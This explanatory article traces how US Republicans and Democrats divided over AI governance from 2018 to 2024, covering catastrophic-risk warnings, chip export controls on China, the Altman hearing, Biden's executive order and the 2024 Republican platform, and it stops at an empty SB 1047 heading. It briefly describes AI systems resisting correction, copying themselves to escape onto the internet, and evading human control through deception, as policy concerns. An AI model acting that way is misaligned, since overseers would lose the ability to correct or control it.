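# How American parties have divided over AI governance: catastrophic-risk warnings and competition with China

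## The dispute, the people in it and how party division is measured

Republicans and Democrats in the United States disagree about how far government should restrain artificial intelligence (AI). The disagreement is recent. In 2024 the House leaders of both parties appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, which agreed on 85 recommendations, according to *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a tally by the Washington news site NOTUS. By September 2026 little of that agreement remained. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump, a Republican, dismissed safety warnings as talk of "things that won't happen", while congressional Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do about it. The argument is largely about whether the people who warn of an AI catastrophe exaggerate, and whether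 restrictions on American companies, at home or in what they sell abroad, would help China overtake the United States.

### Frontier models and the warnings about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, like those that run ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Few companies can afford to build one. A system at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, so legislators need a more stable test and usually count the arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, often alongside a minimum for the developer's spending or revenue. Most bills about catastrophic risk therefore apply to a handful of very large firms and not to the many businesses that only use their products.

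In most of these bills, catastrophic risk means mass-casualty or very costly harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or an AI system disabling a power grid. Existential risk is narrower and means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument for existential risk has three steps, and a sceptic can reject any of them. The first is that developers will build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The second is that developers cannot be sure what goals these systems end up with, because they train them on data instead of writing them line by line. The third is that a system with the wrong goals and more ability than its makers may resist correction, leaving people no second chance to fix the mistake. A senator can believe that AI will help terrorists and still find the third step far-fetched.

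Neither warning clearly belongs to one party, and politicians often mix both with fear of China. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He then warned that China wants to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In written testimony for the same hearing, Beall (2025) distinguished a familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage from a race towards superintelligence that sets "humanity against time and our own creation". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that the session had frightened many of his colleagues, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

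### Chips and export licences

Training a frontier model means repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Advanced AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. A developer links tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months. The same chips then run the finished model for its users. A shortage of chips therefore limits both which models a country can train and how widely it can use them.

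Chips are also easier for a government to control than AI models. Anyone can copy a model's files, but a chip is a physical product that very few companies make. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies.

Export controls target this bottleneck. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that need a licence for certain destinations, and it describes the AI chips on it mainly by processing performance. To ship a listed chip, a company applies to the bureau, naming the product, quantity, buyer and intended use. Officials consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Each rule has a review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case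 judgement. A president can open or close a market by changing only the review policy, without changing the list or needing a vote in Congress. Congress can pass a law to limit this power, but it must override his veto if he objects.

### Two kinds of restriction, and China on every side

A politician can favour rules on American developers without favouring limits on sales abroad, or the reverse. Domestic rules might require a company to test a model before release, publish a safety plan, report accidents or pay for harm. States have written many of these rules, which is why preemption, the use of federal law to override state law, matters so much in this dispute. Export controls restrict only where chips go, leaving developers free to build what they like at home.

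The Policy Circle's *What Congress Is Doing on AI and Why It Matters* describes two bills. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act would establish national rules and limit the spread of state rules. Its supporters say that consistent standards help American firms compete, which is a form of the race argument, the claim that restricting American developers would let China take the lead. The GAIN AI Act would strengthen export controls on advanced chips. Here competition with China is an argument for restriction. The denial case is that withholding chips slows China's AI and protects the American lead.

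Opponents of chip controls also cite competition with China. They argue that sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology and help fund American research, whereas a ban pushes those developers to build a rival industry. So although speakers who talk about beating China usually dislike heavy rules on American laboratories, their views on chip sales are much harder to predict.

### Who has held power

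| Period | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2019 | Trump (Republican) | Republican | Republican |
| January 2019 to January 2021 | Trump (Republican) | Democratic | Republican |
| January 2021 to January 2023 | Biden (Democrat) | Democratic | Democratic (50–50, with the vice president's casting vote) |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Biden (Democrat) | Republican | Democratic |
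| January 2025 to January 2027 | Trump (Republican) | Republican | Republican |
| From January 2027 | Trump (Republican) | Democratic | Democratic |

The last row follows from the elections of November 2026. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers. Sullivan noted after the 2024 election, in *Trump's Republicans win control of US Senate, make gains in House*, that most legislation needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate. National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) put the new Democratic majority there at 54 or slightly more, and Trump can still veto bills. A new AI statute before 2029 will therefore almost certainly need Republican votes, while Trump's Commerce Department keeps control of chip licences.

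### Division between parties and inside them

Elite polarisation is division between the parties' politicians, and mass polarisation is division between their voters. One can exist without the other. NOTUS found Congress increasingly split along party lines on AI while voters of both parties mostly opposed data centres near their homes.

For voters, the usual measure is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a survey question. Its size depends a lot on the question. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points even though majorities in both parties agreed. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats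 and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points, which was the smallest among the eight issues on which the survey compared the two. The second question's gap is probably larger mostly because it named Harris and Trump.

Averages also hide division within a party, and Basu found plenty of it in September 2026. Among Republicans, House Speaker Mike Johnson and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that laboratories worried about the pace could slow themselves down. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating existential risk, and Senator John Thune of South Dakota was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. On the Democratic side, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up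 to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a select committee. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was more conciliatory and co-sponsored a draft framework with Republicans. Mollenkamp's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* contrasts that framework with the sweeping proposals from the party's left.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

Party leaders have taken sides on AI before most voters have. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of what happens next. Party cues, the signals leaders send supporters about their party's position, play a large role in all three.

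John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), argued that people rarely have ready-made opinions and instead form them when a pollster asks, from whatever considerations come to mind. A politician's message adds to those considerations only if a person receives and accepts it, so its chance of success is P(receive) × P(accept, once received). People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also recognise and reject those from the other party. People who ignore politics receive almost none. While leaders of both parties agree, the opinions of attentive Democrats and Republicans shift in the same direction. Once leaders split, attentive partisans diverge, while the opinions of inattentive people hardly change. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a party gap will open first among people who follow the news.

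Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009) describes sorting, the process by which voters' views come to line up with their party's. When party leaders polarise, their cues become clearer, and voters mostly change their views to fit their party and seldom change party to fit their views. Overall opinion need not shift. Suppose the parties are of equal size and 60% of each favours rules for testing AI. After sorting, 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans might favour them. National support is still 60%, but the party gap has grown from zero to 40 points. On AI, Levendusky's account therefore predicts steady national totals and a widening gap between the parties.

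Edward Carmines and James Stimson described a slower and rarer process in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of race in American politics. Members of Congress divided by party over civil rights, voters gradually noticed that the parties now stood for different things, and over many years this shifted some people's party loyalties. Most issues never get this far, because an issue has to stay prominent for a long time and be simple enough for people to react to it instinctively. Losing a job to a machine, or losing control of the machine, is a better candidate than the performance threshold for a chip licence. If AI did follow this path, some voters would eventually choose their party because of it.

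A single poll cannot distinguish sorting from issue evolution, because both widen the gap between the parties. Researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly to see whether they changed their view of AI or their party. The gap could also change without any cue about AI, because people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party runs the government. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily survey, found that average Republican support for AI development exceeded Democratic support from December 2024, just after Republicans had won the presidency and Congress. It offers this explanation as a hypothesis but does not test it.

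In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff sought to explain why leaders divide in the first place by studying state legislatures. They identify four triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who lobbies, and which existing policy field the issue gets attached to. Their survey, from late 2021 and early 2022, drew replies from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties differed over the means, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation.

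Four case studies fit that pattern. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that scores defendants before trial ran into trouble because it required the software to be free of bias. Its backers dropped that requirement but kept the one for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, insurers and civil rights groups fought over discrimination in a bill on insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. A year later the same legislature restricted facial recognition with Republican support, after six academics had spoken or written in favour of the restrictions.

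The evidence is limited in some respects. Only about 2% of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues emailed took part, all four cases are laws that passed, and none concerns frontier models. Still, the framework gives a reason to expect the parties to divide over catastrophic risk. The danger is new and not associated with either party, which favours agreement, but the remedies are licences, mandatory tests and federal offices, which revive an old dispute about the size of government.

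### What each kind of evidence can show

Roll-call votes record how each legislator voted, so researchers can use them to measure party division. *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* (2019) does this for about seven million votes in Congress. It calculates the average distance between Democratic and Republican votes on each bill, which is zero when everyone votes alike and greatest when every Democrat opposes every Republican. *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025) reports that strongly bipartisan votes in favour made up 41% of Senate roll calls in the Congress of 1981–83 and still made up 27% in that of 2021–23. Roll calls are an imperfect measure because party leaders choose what reaches the floor and legislators can vote the same way for very different reasons. For example, the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a block on state AI laws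 does not show that all 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

The most careful roll-call study of AI legislation covers the states. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) began with 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27, and found 32 roll calls with over 1,700 individual votes. The early votes showed little party division, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on other issues. The division came almost entirely from consumer-protection bills. On those bills, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans, so most Republicans still voted in favour. The study found no clear party effect on bills to promote the industry.

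The study used only 32 roll calls, and Parinandi called it "already dated" in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*. The trend since then has been mixed. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) reported legislators of both parties joining to regulate AI and restrain data centres.

Sponsorship data cover the many bills that never get a vote, but sponsoring a bill requires little commitment, and a raw count doesn't measure what the bills contain. Analysts at the Brookings Institution counted 173 state AI bills from Democrats and 84 from Republicans, according to a second-hand report in the trade publication PYMNTS. The count doesn't adjust for which party controlled each legislature. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* links active lawmaking in 2025 to Democratic control, but also to young populations and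 healthy budgets, and states such as California and New York have all three. In Congress, the content of bills may even contradict party stereotypes. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, claims that Republican bills more often target the underlying models, while Democratic bills more often target the people who misuse them.

Speeches are useful early, when there are few votes to study. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) uses about 1.5 million speech turns from 33 parliaments to follow how parties talk about AI and work, because politicians define an issue in public before its party lines settle. For Congress, NOTUS sorted 256 members by their statements and bills (the party totals it gives add up to 255). It rated nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical.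 The reporter says the method was subjective, and politicians influenced the result. The first version rated a dozen more Democrats as "critical", and those ratings changed after their press officers began to call.

A blog post, *What Washington says about AGI*, looked more narrowly at what members of Congress say about AGI. It used one language model to collect their statements and another to score them, and it describes the scores as noisy. The scores showed no party pattern in which members took AGI seriously, and little in which members worried about existential risk, except that Democrats made up the majority of the most worried. The most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China. The two tallies could both be right. Members had split by party over whether they liked AI, but over existential risk they had split only at the extremes.

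Party platforms, the programmes that parties adopt every four years, show what a party's leadership is willing to endorse publicly. They are not binding and omit positions that lost in internal debates.

Surveys are the only direct evidence of what voters think, though people will answer questions on subjects they have barely considered. Researchers also survey officials, who can say in private what they would not say in public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares answers from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less willing than Democrats to regulate, but the two groups differed less over AI's likely effects than over policy, much as in the state legislatures. By 2023 a majority of the Republicans favoured regulation, and the paper reports some sign that the parties were converging.

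## 2018 to 2023: chip controls and early warnings with support from both parties

From 2018 to 2023, Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed that China should not get the most advanced American chips. When warnings about AI reached Congress in 2023, a few senators in each party wanted to license the companies that build it. The sharper disagreements in these years were between Congress and the president, or between politicians and companies, rather than between the parties.

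### The 2018 Act and the first Trump administration

The Commerce Department's power over chip exports rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A 1979 statute had lapsed in 2001, according to International Trade Compliance Update, and presidents had kept the licensing system running by executive order. In February 2018 Ed Royce, a California Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Eliot Engel of New York, its senior Democrat, introduced a bill to make the system permanent. Royce said that Chinese policy increasingly forced American companies to hand over sensitive technology as a condition of doing business in China, National Law Review reported. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. The legislation became law on 13 August as part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to Hogan Lovells' *Export control reform 2.0* (2018).

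The House passed that act by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. Members were voting on the whole defence programme, so the totals show only that the export provisions were not controversial enough to defeat it. The provisions had little immediate effect. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), they left the existing rules for each country unchanged, but required the Commerce Department to lead a continuing effort to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security.

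The main dispute in 2018 was between Trump and senators from both parties. In April the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. Trump then agreed to lift the ban in return for a billion-dollar fine. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, led an effort to restore it. The Senate included the ban in its version of the defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

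After that the administration grew stricter. Its main tool was the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American exporters can't supply without a licence. The Commerce Department added the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019. It then used the foreign direct product rule to extend the licensing requirements for Huawei to chips made abroad with American equipment or software, including those from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to the list.

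The Biden administration built on this work. Its 2022 chip rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), four of the 28 were listed in February 2015, under Barack Obama, over supercomputers that officials linked to nuclear weapons work. Five more were added in June 2019 under Trump, and seven in April 2021 under Biden.

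### What the October 2022 rule measured

The rule of 7 October 2022 went much further, because it covered a type of chip and a whole country instead of named buyers. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800.

The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. The data rate matters because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results.

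Most applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered chip-making equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Factories in China owned by companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries got more lenient, case-by-case review. The Bureau said the need for the equipment controls was too urgent to wait, and it skipped the 2018 Act's procedure for emerging technologies, which includes a public comment period before a rule takes effect.

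The Bureau justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, battlefield decisions and surveillance of citizens. This was an early form of the case for denying China the technology, and a politician could accept it without believing that AI itself might escape human control.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so companies could legally sell China a chip that failed either one. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which has the same processing power but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* pointed out that the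 restrictions "never limited the performance of processors sold to Chinese companies", and that Intel had also adapted its Gaudi 2.

### The October 2023 revision

A year later the Bureau concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability, according to CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. On 17 October 2023 it dropped the data-rate condition. A chip for data centres now needed a licence if its score reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip that do the calculating. A chip that scores 2,000 with an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence. If the area is 600 square millimetres, the density falls to 3.3 and the chip moves to a lighter category, where the exporter notifies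 the Bureau before shipping to China.

The density test addresses buyers who might make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the test with catching the A800 and H800. But the A800 still scored 4,992, so removing the data-rate condition would have caught it even without the density test. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the new threshold as a way to preempt future workarounds.

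Chips designed only for gaming faced lighter restrictions. The revision also extended the controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In CSET's examples, an application to send H100s to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably succeed, while one for Alibaba's subsidiary there would probably fail. Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips from cloud providers, including American ones. CSET was unsure how far the controls would slow China's military use of AI.

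Nvidia designed a chip to stay under these thresholds too. The H20 scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just below the levels that would have required even a notification. In 2025 it became the first chip at issue in the fight over sales to China.

### Who backed the chip rules

Congress never voted on either rule, so the evidence of support comes from votes on related measures and from members' statements. In December 2022 Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, and Cornyn won a ban on federal purchases of products containing chips from SMIC and two other Chinese manufacturers. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with China, with 146 Democrats joining the Republicans. Its Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, and Michael McCaul of Texas, by then the Republican chairman of Foreign Affairs,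 complained that the Biden administration had been too soft and pressed it to close the gaps in its rule.

The main opposition came from industry. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned that controls would push Chinese companies to build their own chips. This argument, the dependence case, had well-funded advocates in 2023, but neither party supported it.

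### The Altman hearing of May 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI familiar to people who had never followed it. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to regulate his industry when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he proposed a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results.

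The most enthusiastic response came from Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, who compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker also supported the idea of a federal AI agency. The clearest argument against one came from Christina Montgomery of IBM, who said that existing regulators could handle much of the work. Graham told her he couldn't understand how she could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever.

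John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it anyway and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. When Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, proposed a safety review before any mass release, like the one for new medicines, Kennedy said it was a good idea but he wasn't sure he agreed with it. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, had trouble imagining a licensing scheme for something so vast, but agreed with Altman that much more powerful systems would need one.

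Most of the other requests had little to do with licences:

- **Liability.** Blumenthal, Durbin and Graham all regretted Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. They did not want AI companies to have the same protection.
- **Elections.** Hawley worried that campaigns or foreign governments would use models to predict and steer voters. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a post redirecting voters from a crowded polling place, and it sent them to a made-up address.
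- **Creators and privacy.** Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted payment for musicians whose songs train AI models, and a national privacy law. Klobuchar wanted payment for local newspapers.
- **Jobs and market power.** Blumenthal called the loss of work his "biggest nightmare". Booker feared that a handful of companies would control the technology.

Senators raised China as a complication. Graham said an international regulator would fail unless it did something about China. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, noted that Beijing wanted AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote systems that strengthen democracy. There was little sign yet of the race argument, and neither senator cited competition with China as a reason to leave American companies alone.

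The tone can suggest more agreement than there was. Nine Democrats and only four Republicans attended. The attendance list does not include Cornyn or Mike Lee of Utah, Republican members of the subcommittee, or Ted Cruz of Texas, a member of the full committee who later became one of the strongest Republican opponents of AI regulation.

### The extinction statement

Existential risk barely came up at the hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded by discussing jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. When pressed, Altman said only that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world".

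Two weeks later Altman endorsed a more direct warning. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California.

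The statement proposed no law, so people who wanted a licensing agency could sign it alongside people who wanted only more research. This probably helped it gather such a wide range of signatures. The lack of a specific proposal also gave politicians little to divide over.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley turned the hearing's ideas into a plan that September. CSET lists five parts: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Companies developing sophisticated models or models for high-risk uses would have to register with the oversight body. People harmed by AI could sue, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight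 of AI*, the body could also audit companies, and Section 230 would not protect AI.

The national security part called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced technology from adversaries. A Democrat and a conservative Republican had thus endorsed strict domestic rules and strict limits on sales abroad in the same document. In 2023, neither seems to have seen a conflict between regulating American companies and competing with China.

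"Make no mistake, there will be regulation", Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing on the plan, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that he hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year. But the framework was a list of principles and did not specify how capable a model must be before it needs a licence. That threshold would determine whether the law covered a few companies or thousands.

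### Schumer's closed forums

Schumer meanwhile worked separately with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The first took place the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing and brought together more than 60 senators, union and civil rights leaders, and executives including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

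That was an easy question, and the forums did not have to produce a text that anyone could vote against. Later ones covered work, elections, privacy and copyright, and one in December dealt with catastrophic scenarios. Hawley refused to attend the first forum and mocked it as a cocktail party for big technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also criticized the closed doors. Both objected to the access the companies were getting, so criticism of the forums, like participation in them, came from both parties.

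### Biden's executive order

Biden acted without Congress on 30 October 2023, when he issued Executive Order 14110. It covered discrimination, workers, privacy, visas for skilled immigrants and the government's own use of AI. Its most important section for frontier models required their developers to report to the government.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because officials feared that a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would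 take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

Developers above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train, how they protected their models' files from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control through deception, which brought a concern from the existential-risk debate into federal policy. Biden also told the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, which addressed part of the gap CSET had noticed in the chip controls.

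Biden's order did not require developers to get permission to train or release anything. It was far weaker than the licensing regime Altman had asked for in May, partly because a president cannot create one on his own. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence.

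That choice drew some of the first Republican objections. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the order would obstruct innovation in the name of safety. Others said that Biden was using an emergency law to regulate an ordinary commercial product without asking Congress. In March 2024 Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". The legal complaint has some force, since an ongoing duty to report on commercial software is very different from an order to produce steel in wartime. But Trump had used the same Act in 2020 to get ventilators made, so Republicans had no general objection to it. By December 2023 Trump was promising to cancel the order.

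This resembles the split over means that Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures. In May a Republican could endorse the idea of a licensing agency, but by November there was an actual federal programme identified with Biden.

### Why no statute followed

In 2023, senators in both parties wanted to act on AI, but their agreement was limited because they had different harms in mind. A bill on songwriters' royalties, for example, would not address bioweapons. Even when a Republican and a Democrat agreed on a bill, another member of either senator's party could block it. In December 2023, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass his short bill with Blumenthal, which would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230. A single senator can block such a request, and Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked this one.

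Several committees could also claim jurisdiction over AI. Blackburn had warned in May that the Commerce and Judiciary Committees would have to decide how to proceed, and that Congress still lacked a national privacy law to build on. Schumer's group did not settle how the committees would proceed. Its conclusions, published in May 2024, left most of the bill writing to them, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. Any Senate bill would also have had to pass the Republican House, which had no Speaker for most of October 2023.

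Chip controls had none of these problems because the 2018 Act had given the Commerce Department permanent authority to control exports. Officials could write a rule in 2022, and another a year later after Nvidia designed chips to get around the first, without a vote in Congress. No comparable law existed for AI developers. A licensing agency needed a new statute, and the closest existing power Biden could find was in a 1950 law that allowed him to ask companies for information.

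## 2024: the Republican platform and the Democrats' dispute over California's SB 1047

The Republican Party adopted Trump's promise to cancel Biden's order in its July 2024 platform. That summer, Democrats in California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill almost entirely about catastrophic risk, over the objections of some of the best-known Democrats in Congress. The state's governor, also a Democrat, then vetoed it.

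### Two sentences in the Republican platform

Republicans kept their 2016 platform in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to NBC New York, so 2024 was their first chance since ChatGPT's release to take an official position on AI. Delegates adopted the new platform on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. It was 50 pages shorter than the old one and had two sentences on AI. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", as Defense One (2024) reported.

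The complaint about innovation was mostly about the future, since few companies, if any, can have felt much of a burden from the order by July. In spring 2024 Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for AI rules, wrote that no publicly known model exceeded 10^26 operations, the order's general threshold for reporting, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the California bill's texts and committee analyses.

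Republicans could cite more examples when they complained about leftwing ideas. Defense One noted that the order had already produced guidance on how agencies use AI in decisions such as government benefits, and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI. Democrats saw this as ordinary civil rights law applied to new tools, but many Republicans saw it as a way to build liberal views about race into software. Google had given them an example in February, when its Gemini image generator drew black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Republicans also worried about free speech, and at the rally where Trump first promised to cancel the order, he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

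Neither sentence of the party's AI plank mentions catastrophic risk or China, although critics of the order were already arguing that it endangered American dominance over rivals such as China, as the Washington Examiner reported.

Ted Cruz set out the objection at greater length in a March 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article with Phil Gramm, a former Texas senator, which contrasted Biden's order with Bill Clinton's hands-off policy towards the early internet. Cruz also distrusted the politics and foreign connections of the AI Safety Institute, a small federal office that Biden's officials had set up to develop tests for frontier models. The institute could not fine a company or stop a release. In July the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill from Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young to give the institute a permanent legal basis, and Cruz attached an amendment against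 federal policies that require AI systems to avoid unequal effects on different groups. In November he asked the attorney general to examine whether a British research centre that had advised on American AI policy should have registered as a foreign agent.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for the split. In a statement in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he said the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing momentum for legislation. He is probably right that it gave Republicans something to oppose. But the House leaders set up their joint task force four months after the order, and Schumer's bipartisan group continued until the following May. The Senate's difficulties with committees and competing priorities also predated the order.

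### The investors who moved to Trump

David Sacks, an investor who later became Trump's AI adviser, co-hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June. On 13 July, after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally, Elon Musk endorsed him. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, said on 16 July that they would support Trump.

AI policy was only one of Andreessen and Horowitz's reasons. They also objected to Biden's proposed tax on unrealised investment gains and to his regulators' treatment of cryptocurrency. On AI, they argued that heavy rules would favour large companies with compliance departments over the start-ups they invest in. J. D. Vance, a former venture capitalist, made a similar point at a Senate hearing on 11 July, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. He worried that when the heads of large technology companies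 warned of terrible dangers and asked for regulation, the resulting rules would protect them from competitors.

This argument gives politicians a reason to discount the warnings but doesn't show that they are false. Andreessen had gone further in a 2023 essay, calling the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error" and arguing that software has no goals or motives of its own. His support for Trump brought the coalition someone who rejected existential risk outright, although Musk, who also backed Trump, had warned about that risk for years. Not all of the industry followed them. More than a hundred venture capitalists pledged their support to Kamala Harris within weeks of her becoming the likely Democratic candidate.

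### What SB 1047 required

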